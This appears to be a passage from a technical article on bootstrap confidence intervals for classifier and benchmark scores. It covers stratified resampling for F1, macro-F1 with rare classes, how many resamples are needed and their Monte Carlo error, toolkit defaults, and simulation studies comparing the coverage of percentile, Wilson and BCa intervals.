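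Stratifying also changes what the interval measures. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, separate three sources of uncertainty in a confusion matrix: the prevalence, the share of positives the classifier finds, and the share of negatives it classifies correctly. Drawing the four counts from a multinomial distribution is equivalent to drawing the number of positives, then how many of those the classifier finds, and then how many negatives it flags by mistake. Stratified resampling keeps the number of positives fixed, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the prevalence.

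Another random batch of 833 forum sentences would contain about 70 to 104 suggestions. Holding the number at 87 removes 27% of the variance of F1 and narrows its interval from ±6.7 points to ±5.7, while the accuracy interval stays at ±1.7. F1 is more sensitive to the number of suggestions because it weighs false positives against true positives. A batch with fewer suggestions gives fewer true positives but about as many false positives, so F1 falls even though the classifier has not changed.

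Metrics that add rates calculated separately within each class do not have this problem. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* uses metrics of this kind, related to the Youden index (the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus one). For one of these metrics, measured on 93 patients, resampling with fixed class counts gave an interval of 0.782 to 0.978, and resampling whole patient records gave 0.794 to 0.976.

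Whether to stratify the resampling for F1 depends on how the researchers assembled the test. If they decided in advance how many positives to include, the design fixes the prevalence and, as Tötsch and Hoffmann point out, they know it exactly, so stratified resampling is correct. This may well be true of a security benchmark whose compilers choose how many attacks and harmless prompts to include. The suggestion task's organisers, however, kept the class shares they found in a random sample. The number of suggestions, 87, was therefore a matter of chance, and ordinary resampling is the right choice.

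Stratified resampling can hide much of the uncertainty in F1, as an example from Zou and colleagues shows. They tested on 81 brain scans, 21 of them from patients with Alzheimer's disease, and one of their decision rules labelled every scan as Alzheimer's. Each stratified resample therefore contains 21 true positives and 60 false positives, so F1 is always 42/102, and the published interval runs from 0.4118 to 0.4118. Ordinary resampling would give roughly 0.29 to 0.53.

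Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, built a formula-based interval for F1 that also holds the number of positives fixed. In simulated tests with 150 items, 60 of them positive, a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, their intervals averaged 0.120 wide, compared with 0.160 to 0.170 for the four methods that Lam and colleagues tested. When precision equaled or exceeded recall, the advantage mostly disappeared. Low precision matters because the F1 of a classifier that raises many false alarms depends heavily on the number of real positives.

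Hsu and colleagues present the shorter intervals as a gain in precision. This is fair for their simulations, where every test had 60 positives. It is less convincing for their medical example, a study of Down's syndrome screening in 15,841 pregnancies, 38 of them affected. Standard screening found 30 of the 38 but also flagged 854 unaffected pregnancies, for an F1 of 0.065. Their interval runs from 0.054 to 0.077, while the indirect Wilson interval runs from 0.046 to 0.091, about twice as wide. The study enrolled women from the general prenatal population, so the number of affected pregnancies was not fixed in advance. Another 15,841 pregnancies could easily include 30 or 45 affected ones, so the wider interval is the better guide to the F1 of screening in that population.

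### Macro-F1 and its rarest classes

Because macro-F1 weights all classes equally, a class with few items can dominate its interval. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, illustrate this with a test of 100 items in three classes. Their formula for the variance of macro-F1 comes from the same multinomial model. The last column here applies the F1 variance formula to each class separately:

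| Class | Items | Found | ν | F1 | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 0.308 | ±33 points |
| 2 | 74 | 70 | 81 | 0.927 | ±4 points |
| 3 | 19 | 15 | 21 | 0.833 | ±13 points |

Macro-F1 is 0.689, with an interval from 0.562 to 0.817. Micro-F1, which equals accuracy here, is 0.87, with an interval from 0.804 to 0.936, about half as wide. Class 1 has 7% of the items but accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variance of macro-F1. Adding twenty items from class 1 would narrow the macro-F1 interval more than adding a thousand from class 2, which would hardly change it.

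The scarce class can also be the negative one. Tötsch and Hoffmann re-examined 24 published classifiers with small test sets, only one of them originally reported with confidence intervals. One classifier judges whether a cocaine sample is of high purity, which can affect a criminal sentence. It recognised all 26 high-purity samples and six of the eight low-purity ones. Their 95% Bayesian interval for its recognition rate is 89% to almost 100% on high-purity samples, but 43% to 95% on low-purity ones. Macro-F1 would give the eight low-purity samples together as much weight as the 26 high-purity ones.

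On the forum test, BERT's F1 for ordinary sentences is 0.963, with a half-width of one point. Averaging this with the F1 for suggestions gives a macro-F1 of 0.852. Its half-width is 3.7 points, little more than half that of the F1 for suggestions alone. The interval is narrower only because half of macro-F1 comes from ordinary sentences, which are plentiful and easy to classify. André and colleagues found no consistent difference in width between macro- and micro-averaged metrics in medical imaging, although macro-averaged metrics needed more samples to reach the same coverage. Macro-F1 therefore does not always have the wider interval, but its width usually depends on a minority of the items.

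### Prevalence and width

Suppose a classifier has a precision and a recall of 0.6 on every test, so that F1 is always 0.6, and each test has 2,000 items. The variance formula gives these half-widths:

| Prevalence | Positives | ν | F1 half-width | Accuracy | Accuracy half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,400 | ±2.5 points | 60% | ±2.1 points |
| 10% | 200 | 280 | ±5.7 points | 92% | ±1.2 points |
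| 5% | 100 | 140 | ±8.0 points | 96% | ±0.9 points |
| 1% | 20 | 28 | ±18 points | 99.2% | ±0.4 points |

As positives become rarer, the F1 interval widens and the accuracy interval narrows. The classifier finds 60% of the positives in every row, and 60% of the items it flags are correct. At a given precision and recall, the F1 half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of positives, so a test with 5% prevalence needs 20,000 items to match the ±2.5 points that a balanced test reaches with 2,000. (With only 28 relevant items, the bottom row is a rough figure.)

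The pregnancy study has an even smaller share of positives, about one in 417. A newer blood test that analyses fragments of fetal DNA detected all 38 affected pregnancies and raised nine false alarms. Its accuracy was 99.94%, with a half-width of less than 0.04 percentage points. Its F1 was 0.894, and Hsu and colleagues give a Wald interval of 0.825 to 0.963. The F1 interval is about 185 times as wide as the accuracy interval because F1 ignores true negatives and so depends on only 47 of the 15,841 pregnancies.

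Anyone planning a test should therefore work out how many positives it needs before setting its total size. Anglin calculates that measuring a recall of 0.90 to within 5 points at the 95% level takes 138 positive items. At 10% prevalence, researchers would have to label about 1,380 texts to find that many. An F1 interval of ±2.5 points on the forum test would take about 6,000 sentences, including some 620 suggestions.

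Seeking out extra positives, which Tötsch and Hoffmann describe as common in medical testing, takes less work. It narrows the interval but also raises the F1 score. In the suggestion task, about a quarter of the training sentences are suggestions, as are half of the 592 validation sentences that Lam and colleagues used to choose BERT's settings. If BERT still found 88.5% of suggestions and wrongly flagged 5.9% of other sentences, its F1 would be about 0.86 with 25% suggestions and 0.91 with 50%, compared with 0.74 on the test. Both values are well above the top of the test's interval, which applies only to forums where about one sentence in ten is a suggestion.

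## How many resamples are enough: from 500 to 10,000

The interval for the medical questions came from 1,000 resamples, and the security benchmark used 10,000. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) use several resample counts in *RideWay*, a test for AI agents that book car rides in Chinese. Its scoring formula marks a successful booking down for each unnecessary message to the passenger and each unnecessary tool call (a request the agent sends to the booking system). To set the two penalties, they asked people which of two successful conversations was more efficient. From 320 such votes, they estimated that the penalty for an unnecessary message is 2.01 times the penalty for an unnecessary tool call, with a 90% interval from 1.40 to 2.96.

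The team used 2,500 resamples for that interval, 10,000 for the share of new votes that the formula predicts correctly, and 5,000 for its leaderboard of models. It had first calculated the intervals for the penalties with 500 resamples, and reports that they did not change at 2,500. Whether 500 was enough depends on what the number of resamples, B, affects.

### What more resamples change

Hesterberg distinguishes two sources of randomness in a bootstrap interval, the choice of test items and the computer's random draws. A test of n items has a finite number of possible resamples, so in principle a computer could score them all. The percentiles of those scores form the ideal interval, whose width depends only on the items and on n. A program that draws 1,000 resamples is sampling at random from the complete set, so the number of resamples, B, affects only how closely the program's interval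 matches the ideal one.

The formula from Han and colleagues agreed with the human vote on 59 of 75 new pairs of conversations, or 78.7%. Their 10,000 resamples gave a 90% interval from 71% to 87%, and a million would give practically the same one. Halving its width would take about 300 pairs. The same paper correlates efficiency scores with success rates for the twelve models with the highest efficiency scores. Resampling those models 10,000 times gives an interval from −0.664 to 0.420, which covers more than half of the possible range from −1 to 1, and more resamples would not make up for having only twelve models.

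More resamples do not move an interval towards the true score. If a model with a true accuracy of 72% scores 75% on a test of 2,000 items, its 95% interval runs from about 73.1% to 76.9% and misses the true accuracy, regardless of the number of resamples.

### The Monte Carlo error of an interval's ends

The random difference between the program's interval and the ideal one is the Monte Carlo error. The binomial distribution gives its size:

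1. By definition, 2.5% of all possible resamples score below the ideal lower end, so each random resample has a 2.5% chance of landing there.
2. Among B random resamples, the number that land there has a mean of 0.025B and a standard deviation of √(0.025 × 0.975 × B). For B = 1,000 that is 25, give or take 4.9.
3. The program reports the 25th-lowest score, which is therefore typically about five places in the ranking away from the ideal end. Five places in 1,000 are half a percentage point, so the program may in effect report the 2nd or the 3rd percentile instead of the 2.5th.
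4. How far five places move the score depends on how closely the scores are packed. At 1.96 standard errors from the centre, a normal curve has a height of 0.0584, so a step of one hundredth of a standard error passes about 0.058% of the resamples. Dividing the error in rank by this height gives

Monte Carlo error of one end ≈ √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) / 0.0584 = 2.67/√B standard errors.

For the model that scores 75% on 2,000 items, the standard error is 0.97 points. The table applies the formula to its 95% interval:

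| B | Resamples below the lower end | Error of one end, in standard errors | Error of one end, in points | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 ± 2 | 0.19 | 0.18 | ±1.9 points |
| 500 | 12.5 ± 3.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | ±1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 25 ± 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | ±1.9 points |
| 2,500 | 62.5 ± 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 250 ± 16 | 0.03 | 0.03 | ±1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 2,500 ± 49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | ±1.9 points |

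The half-width is the same in every row, but an individual interval may be too wide or too narrow, typically by about 3% at 1,000 resamples and 1% at 10,000.

One item is worth 0.05 percentage points on this test, so 1,000 resamples place each end of the interval within an item or two of the value that unlimited resamples would give, and 10,000 within about half an item. Two teams that each drew 1,000 resamples from the same results could easily report lower ends of 73.0% and 73.2%, so a second decimal would be noise. Fixing the random seed gives the same digits on every run but does not make them more accurate.

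Solving the formula for the number of resamples shows that about 7.1 × p(1 − p) × n resamples bring the typical error of an interval endpoint down to one item. The 2,000-item test needs about 2,700. GPT-5.2's 639 medical questions need about 1,100, which fits the one-question discrepancy left by the published 1,000 resamples. The 75 pairs of conversations need only 90, because a single pair is worth 1.3 points. Han and colleagues therefore used their largest number of resamples on an interval that hardly needed them, probably because rescoring 75 pairs takes almost no time, whereas each resample of the 320 votes requires fitting the penalties again.

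The formula also helps to judge the paper's check at 500 resamples. For a 90% interval the constant is 2.11 instead of 2.67, because resamples are more closely packed around the 5th percentile. If the penalty ratio is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, 500 resamples leave a typical error of 0.06 in the upper end, 2.96, and 0.03 in the lower end, 1.40. An exact match to the second decimal at 2,500 resamples would have been partly luck, so "unchanged" probably means that the ends moved too little to matter. The paper's main conclusion, that messages carry a larger penalty than tool calls, holds if the ratio is above 1, and an error of 0.03 in the lower end is too small to change that.

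When the resampled scores are skewed, the end of the interval in the longer tail has a larger Monte Carlo error than the formula gives, because fewer resamples land near it. Hesterberg's example is a set of 23 telephone repair times, a few of them very long. With 10,000 resamples, the interval for the mean ran from 10.09 to 25.40. The Monte Carlo error was 0.066 at the lower end and 0.141 at the upper, while the formula gives about 0.11 for both.

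Hesterberg found these errors by bootstrapping the resampled means themselves. This involves drawing 10,000 values with replacement from the 10,000 resampled means, computing the two percentiles, and repeating the process many times. The standard deviation of each percentile across the repeats is its Monte Carlo error. The method works for any metric and doesn't require rescoring test items, so it suits F1 on tests with few positives, where skew is common.

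BERT's F1 on the forum sentences is 0.740, with a standard error of 0.034, so 1,000 resamples leave an error of about 0.003 in each end of the confidence interval. The four formulas that Lam and colleagues compared give lower ends from 0.664 to 0.674. On that test, the choice of formula matters more than whether 1,000 or 10,000 resamples are used.

### Why programs draw 999 or 9,999

Many programs use 999 or 9,999 resamples instead of 1,000 or 10,000. The rule behind this, given in Poi's (2004) Stata column *From the help desk*, is that the ends of a 95% interval from B resamples are exact only if 0.025 × (B + 1) is a whole number. The sorted scores of B resamples divide the scale into B + 1 gaps, and one further resample would be equally likely to fall into any of them. With 999 resamples, 25 of the 1,000 gaps lie below the 25th score, so that score marks exactly 2.5%. With 1,000 resamples,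 the right position is 25.025, between two scores, so the program has to interpolate or round.

André and colleagues give a looser version of the rule, saying that an odd number of resamples makes the usual percentiles coincide with actual resamples. This is always true of the median, but the ends of a 95% interval need B + 1 to be a multiple of 40. For their largest simulated tests they used 3,499 resamples, which puts the lower end at position 87.5. The slip is harmless because neighbouring scores at that position are about 0.005 standard errors apart, and the Monte Carlo error at 3,499 resamples is nine times as large. For the same reason, an interval computed from 1,000 resamples doesn't need to be redone with 999.

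### Quantities that need fewer or more resamples

Estimating a standard error takes fewer resamples than estimating the endpoints of a percentile interval, because every resampled score contributes to the standard deviation, while an endpoint depends on the few scores in the tail. For near-normal scores, the relative error of a bootstrap standard error is about 1/√(2B), or 5% at 200 resamples and 2.2% at 1,000. If researchers build the interval as the score ± 1.96 bootstrap standard errors, each endpoint has a Monte Carlo error of 1.39/√B standard errors. This is about half the error for a percentile interval, so they need only about a quarter of the resamples for the same precision. However, an interval built this way is always symmetric, so it cannot reflect the skew that often makes the bootstrap attractive for F1.

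A 99% interval needs more resamples than a 95% interval because its ends lie further out. With B = 1,000, only about five resamples, give or take two, fall beyond each end. The constant in the formula rises from 2.67 to 4.88, so a 99% interval needs about 3.3 times as many resamples for the same precision.

Small p-values need the most resamples. A resampling test estimates a p-value as the share of resamples with a result at least as extreme as the observed one, and Hesterberg gives the Monte Carlo standard error of this estimate as about √(p(1 − p)/B), where B is the number of resamples. If the exact p-value is 0.001, a thousand resamples contain one such result on average, but often none or two. Estimating a p-value to within 10% with 95% probability takes about 15,000 resamples when p is 0.025 and about 380,000 when p is 0.001. Programs usually add one to both the count of extreme results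 and the number of resamples, so 999 resamples can't produce a p-value below 0.001.

### Advice on B since 1986

Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, showed that the coverage of the percentile-t interval depends little on B. This interval measures how far each resample's estimate lies from the original one in units of that resample's own standard error. For continuous data, its coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Hall proved that this faster rate holds for any B, as long as the intended coverage is a multiple of 1/(B + 1). By that condition, even 19 resamples would be enough for a 95% interval.

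Hall added that a small number of resamples, B, can lengthen the interval. This also happens to percentile intervals when B is very small. With 39 resamples, the interval runs from the lowest resampled score to the highest and is on average about 10% too wide. With 999, it is on average less than 0.5% too wide.

In 1993 Efron and Robert Tibshirani advised as few as 25 and at most 200 resamples for a standard error, and 1,000 for a confidence interval. Andrews and Buchinsky proposed in 2000 that researchers should calculate B for each problem. Poi sets out their method for standard errors. The researcher first chooses a tolerance d, the largest acceptable difference, in percent, from the result of infinitely many resamples, and the probability of staying within it. Three steps follow:

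1. Assume that the resampled estimates are normal and calculate B = 10,000 × z² × 0.5 / d², where z is 1.96 for a probability of 95% and 2.58 for 99%.
2. Draw that many resamples and measure how heavy the tails of their distribution are.
3. Recalculate B with the measured tails, and draw more resamples if the new number is larger.

Poi applies this to a regression on 74 cars, with a tolerance of 5% and a probability of 99%. The first step gives 1,326 resamples. The tails are slightly heavier than those of a normal distribution, so the requirement rises to 1,454 and Poi draws another 128. With a tolerance of 10% and a probability of 95%, the first step gives 192, close to the upper figure from 1993.

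Hesterberg recommends far more resamples, and explains that the older advice came from adding the Monte Carlo error to the uncertainty from the sample itself. By that standard, 1,000 resamples are plenty. The two errors combine as squares, so a Monte Carlo error of 0.084 standard errors raises the total uncertainty of an interval endpoint from 1 standard error to only 1.004. Hesterberg prefers to treat the data as fixed and consider only the variation from random resampling, so that two people who analyse the same data get nearly the same answer: "Data is valuable, and computer time is cheap."

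Hesterberg therefore sets a stricter requirement, a 95% chance that between 2.25% and 2.75% of all possible resamples lie below the reported lower end. Solving 1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / B) = 0.0025 gives B = 14,982. On the 2,000-item test, that many resamples keeps each end within about 0.04 points of its ideal value, which is less than one item. Hesterberg rounds down to 10,000 for routine use and advises more when a result is borderline.

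Using more resamples is sensible for a single published interval because they take little extra compute. But Hesterberg notes that an interval does not need a large B to have the right coverage. With few resamples, some intervals come out too short and others too long, and these errors roughly balance. Hesterberg compares this to tossing a coin and computing a 96% interval for heads and a 94% interval for tails. The overall coverage would be right, but the ends would vary for reasons unrelated to the data.

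Simulation studies, which compute thousands of intervals to measure coverage, can therefore use a smaller B. When their largest tests required too much computation, André and colleagues cut both the number of simulated tests and the number of resamples per test to about 3,500. This reduced the resampled scores per setting from 100 million to roughly 12 million.

For the rest of their study they kept 9,999 resamples, the default in SciPy, a scientific computing library for Python. They cite Hesterberg's recommendation and a 2023 psychology paper which found that 1,000 is often enough but that there is seldom a good reason not to use 10,000. Using Efron's 1987 formula, they calculate an error of 1.28% at 9,999 resamples. (Dividing the Monte Carlo error of one endpoint by the half-width gives a similar figure, 1.4%.) They also expect that most users will never change the default, so a study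 of how intervals behave in practice should use it too.

### What evaluation software does by default

SciPy's *bootstrap* function draws 9,999 resamples by default and returns a BCa interval, which adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. Its documentation describes the percentile method as "rarely used in practice", although Han and colleagues use it throughout their paper. Users who want more precision can pass an earlier result back to the function and add resamples, so they can easily follow Hesterberg's advice on borderline results without starting again.

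Toolkits for evaluating language models have default resample counts ranging from 1,000 to 100,000. Inspect, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defaults to 1,000 for both a bootstrap standard error and a percentile interval, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. But Inspect uses the bootstrap only on request. Its general interval function uses a formula, and UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval for accuracy. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator uses 10,000 resamples for a 95% interval. LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program that runs models on many benchmarks, defaults to 100,000, according to its *Entry Points* documentation.

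The harness uses 100,000 resamples to estimate standard errors, the quantity that needs the fewest resamples. This reduces their Monte Carlo error to about 0.2%. The 1,000 resamples in Inspect leave an error of about 2%, which changes a half-width of 1.9 points by only 0.04 points.

For a single model's score, computing time is seldom a reason to keep B small. The binomial distribution gives the bootstrap interval for accuracy without any resampling, and a program can draw F1's four totals directly from a multinomial distribution, so 10,000 resamples take a fraction of a second even on a very large test. Computing time matters when each resample requires slow work, such as refitting the penalties in the ride-booking formula. A researcher can then start with 1,000 resamples, bootstrap the results to estimate the Monte Carlo error, and add more only if an error of that size could change the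 conclusion.

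## How often the intervals contain the true score: four simulation studies

With enough resamples a bootstrap interval comes close to its ideal form, but the ideal interval may itself miss the true score more than 5% of the time. Since nobody knows the true score behind a real benchmark, researchers measure coverage on simulated tests:

1. They choose a population and work out the model's true score on it.
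2. They draw a test of n items at random from that population and score the model.
3. They build an interval from those n items alone.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times and count the share of intervals that contain the true score.

Measured coverage, the share of simulated intervals that contain the true score, has sampling error. A measured coverage of 95% is accurate to about ±0.4 percentage points with 10,000 simulated tests and ±1.4 points with 1,000.

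### Counting the hits on a 20-question test

Accuracy on a short test can take so few values that a reader can calculate how often the intervals contain the true score without running a simulation. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 90% takes a 20-question test. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each score, and each score determines one percentile interval (assuming unlimited resamples) and one Wilson interval.

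| Correct answers | Chance | Percentile interval | Contains 90%? | Wilson interval | Contains 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2% | 100% to 100% | no | 84% to 100% | yes |
| 19 | 27.0% | 85% to 100% | yes | 76% to 99% | yes |
| 18 | 28.5% | 75% to 100% | yes | 70% to 97% | yes |
| 17 | 19.0% | 70% to 100% | yes | 64% to 95% | yes |
| 16 | 9.0% | 60% to 95% | yes | 58% to 92% | yes |
| 15 | 3.2% | 55% to 90% | just | 53% to 89% | no |
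| 14 | 0.9% | 50% to 90% | just | 48% to 85% | no |
| 13 or fewer | 0.2% | ends below 90% | no | ends below 90% | no |

Adding up the probabilities of the outcomes whose intervals contain the true score gives a coverage of 87.6% for the percentile interval and 95.7% for the Wilson interval. Nearly all the percentile interval's misses come from the top row, where the model gets every question right, which happens one time in eight.

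### Why high scores make the interval too narrow

Bootstrap resampling treats the observed score as the true one. On 20 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 6.7 points. If it gets 19 right, the resamples have a standard error of only 4.9 points, and if it gets all 20 right, their standard error is zero. If it gets 16 right, their standard error is 8.9 points. The interval is therefore too narrow when luck raises the score and too wide when luck lowers it. The normal formula has the same flaw, which the Wilson interval avoids.

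A percentile interval always misses when the model makes no mistakes, unless the true accuracy is exactly 100%. Its coverage therefore cannot exceed the chance that the test contains at least one mistake:

| True accuracy | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 54% | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 98% | 26% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
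| 99% | 14% | 39% | 63% | 87% |

These are upper limits, and actual coverage is usually a little lower. To keep the chance of a perfect score under 2.5%, a test needs about 3.7 / (1 − p) items, where p is the true accuracy. That is about 72 items at 95% accuracy and 367 at 99%.

The ceilings account for the worst results in Anglin's simulations of single proportions such as accuracy and recall, which used 10 to 250 items and true values from 0.50 to 0.95. At a true value of 0.95 and 20 items, the percentile and normal intervals both had coverage of 0.66, close to the ceiling of 0.64. With 10 items, their coverage was 0.38 and 0.40, against a ceiling of 0.40. Anglin found that the percentile intervals that missed the true value mostly lay above it, which makes the method optimistic.

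Coverage was also erratic, dropping sharply at some test sizes and recovering a few items later. This happens because accuracy moves in steps of 1/n. Adding one item can shift the interval for a common score just enough that it no longer contains the true value. The Wilson interval's coverage also fluctuates, but less. Its lowest coverage in Anglin's simulations was 0.89, at 11 items and a true value of 0.95.

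The flaw matters to anyone who reads a narrow interval as a sign of an easy task. A model makes few mistakes on an easy task, so the percentile interval comes out too narrow. On a short test, part of the apparent precision therefore comes from the method.

### Tests of up to 100 questions

Bowyer and colleagues simulated language-model benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each of 100 true accuracies drawn at random between 0% and 100%, they ran 200 simulated tests of each size, using 10,000 resamples for every bootstrap interval. Both the normal and the bootstrap intervals fell well short of their intended coverage on small tests. At 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals did much better.

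The design favours the Bayesian intervals. They use a prior in which every accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally plausible, and the simulation draws its true accuracies from the same distribution. This match guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with true accuracies clustered around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the tests grew.

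### Medical images: 228 pairs of model and task

André and colleagues based their simulations on real models and datasets rather than an even spread of true accuracies. They used 12 medical image classification tasks, including retina photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, with 19 trained models for each. For each of the 228 task-model pairs, they smoothed the model's raw class scores on real test images into a continuous distribution, which they treated as the population. They drew 10,000 tests of each size from it and, for each bootstrap method, computed an interval from 9,999 resamples of each test.

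On tests of 10 images, percentile intervals for accuracy contained the true score 91% of the time for the median pair, compared with nearly 95% for Wilson intervals. Wilson intervals did better at every test size up to 250 images, but the difference was large enough to matter only below about 25. Coverage at 10 images has limited practical importance anyway, because the typical interval spans about half of the scale from 0 to 1.

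Percentile intervals for accuracy needed about 50 images to reach 94% coverage, while those for balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class recalls, needed three times as many. Accuracy is the micro-averaged counterpart of balanced accuracy. André and colleagues found that for every metric they could average both ways, including F1, intervals for the macro-averaged score had lower coverage than those for the micro-averaged score at all nine test sizes from 10 to 250. They attributed this to the smaller effective sample behind a macro average, since each class's score depends on that class's own items.

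In theory, the coverage error of such intervals shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Based on the 94% figures, coverage would be about 95 − 50/n percent for accuracy and 95 − 150/n percent for balanced accuracy. The first formula gives 90% at 10 images, close to the measured 91%. The second gives 92% at 50 images, where André and colleagues report about 92.5%. For a typical model and task, coverage is therefore close to 95% by a few hundred images, even for a macro-averaged score.

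On tests of 50 images, 15 of the 228 pairs had unusually low coverage for accuracy, and all 15 came from datasets with unequal classes. Seven of them, with coverage between 57% and 69%, involved one collection of 6,541 skin images, 98% of which belong to one class. All seven models had an accuracy of 98%. A program that gives every image the common label would score 98.2% and make no mistakes on 41% of the 50-image tests, so its intervals could contain the true score on at most 59% of them. Six of the seven models had coverage between 57% and 59%.

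André and colleagues link these failures to class imbalance. Imbalance affects accuracy indirectly, by giving even a useless classifier a score near 100%. The same problem would arise on a balanced dataset if a model was 98% accurate. The other eight failures were milder, with coverage from 89% to 92%, and most involved models below 20% accuracy, near the other end of the scale.

Class imbalance directly lowers the coverage of intervals for balanced accuracy. Coverage was unusually low for 23 pairs and fell to 8% for one of them. André and colleagues count 18 of the 23 as imbalanced. Thirteen came from the skin images, where a test of 50 contains on average less than one image of the rare class, and none 41% of the time. Recall for that class makes up half of the score, yet it depends on one or two images, or none.

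The true scores in this study are those of the smoothed populations, which only approximate real patients. André and colleagues reran the whole analysis with three other ways of smoothing and reached the same conclusions.

### F1 when one text in ten is positive

To measure coverage for F1, Anglin simulated texts, 10% of them in the positive class, and set true precision and true recall each to one of six values between 0.50 and 0.95. For each of the 36 combinations and each test size from 30 to 500 texts, Anglin drew 1,000 tests and computed intervals from 2,000 resamples.

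On tests of 30 to 100 texts, the coverage of the percentile interval rarely reached 90%. On tests of 100 to 300 texts, it was often still below 95%. A classifier with a precision and recall of 0.95 shows why coverage improves slowly as tests get larger. It misclassifies one text in a hundred, so on a test of 100 texts it makes no mistakes 37% of the time. F1 is then 1 in every resample, and the interval from 1 to 1 misses the true F1 of 0.95. The chance of making no mistakes is still 5% at 300 texts and falls to 0.7% at 500.

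Anglin's pseudo-count bootstrap, which adds one invented item to each cell of the confusion matrix, helps here too. Suppose the classifier finds all ten positives in 100 texts and raises no false alarms. The adjusted matrix has 11 true positives, 1 false positive, 1 false negative and 91 true negatives. Its F1 is 22/24, or 0.92, and the interval, roughly 0.77 to 1, contains the true value. In the simulations, the adjusted intervals almost always reached 95% coverage.

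Adding more invented items is not better. In the simulations of single proportions, Anglin also tried two invented successes and two invented failures instead of one of each. The intervals that missed the true value then often lay entirely below it rather than above it.

The four invented items have an F1 of 0.5 on their own, so they pull every score towards 0.5. This helps when a high score comes from only a few positives. The effect on weak classifiers is less certain, because Anglin's simulations cover only precision and recall of 0.5 or higher, at 10% prevalence.

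Bowyer and colleagues derived almost the same procedure from Bayesian statistics. They also add one to each of the four counts, which amounts to assuming in advance that every division of the items among the four cells is equally plausible. They then draw 2,000 random sets of four shares from the resulting Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over shares that add up to 1), compute F1 from each set, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. In their simulations, these intervals had close to the intended coverage, while percentile bootstrap intervals for F1 were consistently too short. The positive class made up half of the items on average, so bootstrap intervals can be too short even when the positive class is not rare.

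### What BCa adjusts, and where it fails

Statisticians developed other bootstrap intervals partly to correct errors like these. The BCa interval ("bias-corrected and accelerated"), which Efron introduced in 1987, uses the same resampled scores as the percentile interval but reads off different percentiles. It needs two numbers:

1. The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of resampled scores that lie at or below the observed score. If the share is one half, z₀ is zero.
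2. The acceleration a measures skew. The program leaves out each test item in turn, rescores the model on the rest, and calculates how lopsided those n scores are.

The lower end of a 95% interval is then the percentile

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)) ),

where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. The upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If both corrections are zero, the formula returns the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

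For a model that gets 45 of 50 questions right, the acceleration for accuracy, a = (1 − 2p) / (6√(np(1 − p))), is −0.063. Ignoring the small bias correction, BCa then uses the 1.3rd and 96th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. This moves the interval from 82%–98% to 80%–96%, close to the Wilson interval of 79%–96%.

When the model makes no mistakes, every resample and every leave-one-out score is 100%, so the formula for the acceleration a divides zero by zero and BCa cannot adjust the interval. This helps to explain why BCa intervals contained the true accuracy only 88% of the time on the 10-image tests, compared with 91% for the percentile method. Anglin found that BCa coverage remained a problem below 50 items at a true value of 0.90 and below 75 items at 0.95. BCa did improve on the percentile method for F1 on small tests in the medical image study.

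BCa fails badly for medians. Leaving out one item at a time gives at most three different medians, so the values used to compute the acceleration a contain almost no information about skew. In the simulations by André and colleagues, BCa coverage for medians got worse as the tests grew. Few people report the median of a classifier's results, but some report medians for scores on a scale, and SciPy uses BCa by default.

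The "basic" or reverse percentile bootstrap reflects the percentile interval around the observed score. If the score is s and the percentile interval runs from L to U, the basic interval runs from 2s − U to 2s − L. For 19 correct answers out of 20, the percentile interval of 85% to 100% becomes 90% to 105%. The reflection puts the longer side of the interval above the score, where there is no room for the true accuracy, and shortens the side where the true accuracy is more likely to lie. André and colleagues found that basic intervals had the worst coverage in the great majority of settings. In a comparison with percentile intervals, a shift of only 0.003 on average cost them about two points of coverage. The one exception was macro-averaged average precision, a score for how well a model ranks items. (What Anglin calls the "basic percentile bootstrap" is the ordinary percentile interval.)

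### "Robust" or best avoided?

André and colleagues conclude that the percentile bootstrap is the most robust method across settings. Arawjo simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns researchers against bootstrap intervals. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, partly because they rest on different standards.

In the medical study, "robust" means robust relative to other methods, mainly BCa and basic, across 14 metrics. In André and colleagues' decision tree for practitioners, a method gets full marks if its coverage is at least 92% for the median pair of model and task and at least 90% near the bottom of the range. Arawjo aims for coverage of 95% or slightly more, so a method with 92.5% coverage would pass the first standard but fail the second. Arawjo's evalstats software chooses an interval method based on the type of data and the size of the test, and it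 reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

The stricter standard has no drawback for accuracy on a small test. The Wilson interval had better coverage in every comparison described here and takes one line of code, and in the medical study its better coverage did not come from extra width. The percentile method's robustness is useful for metrics that have no formula like Wilson's.

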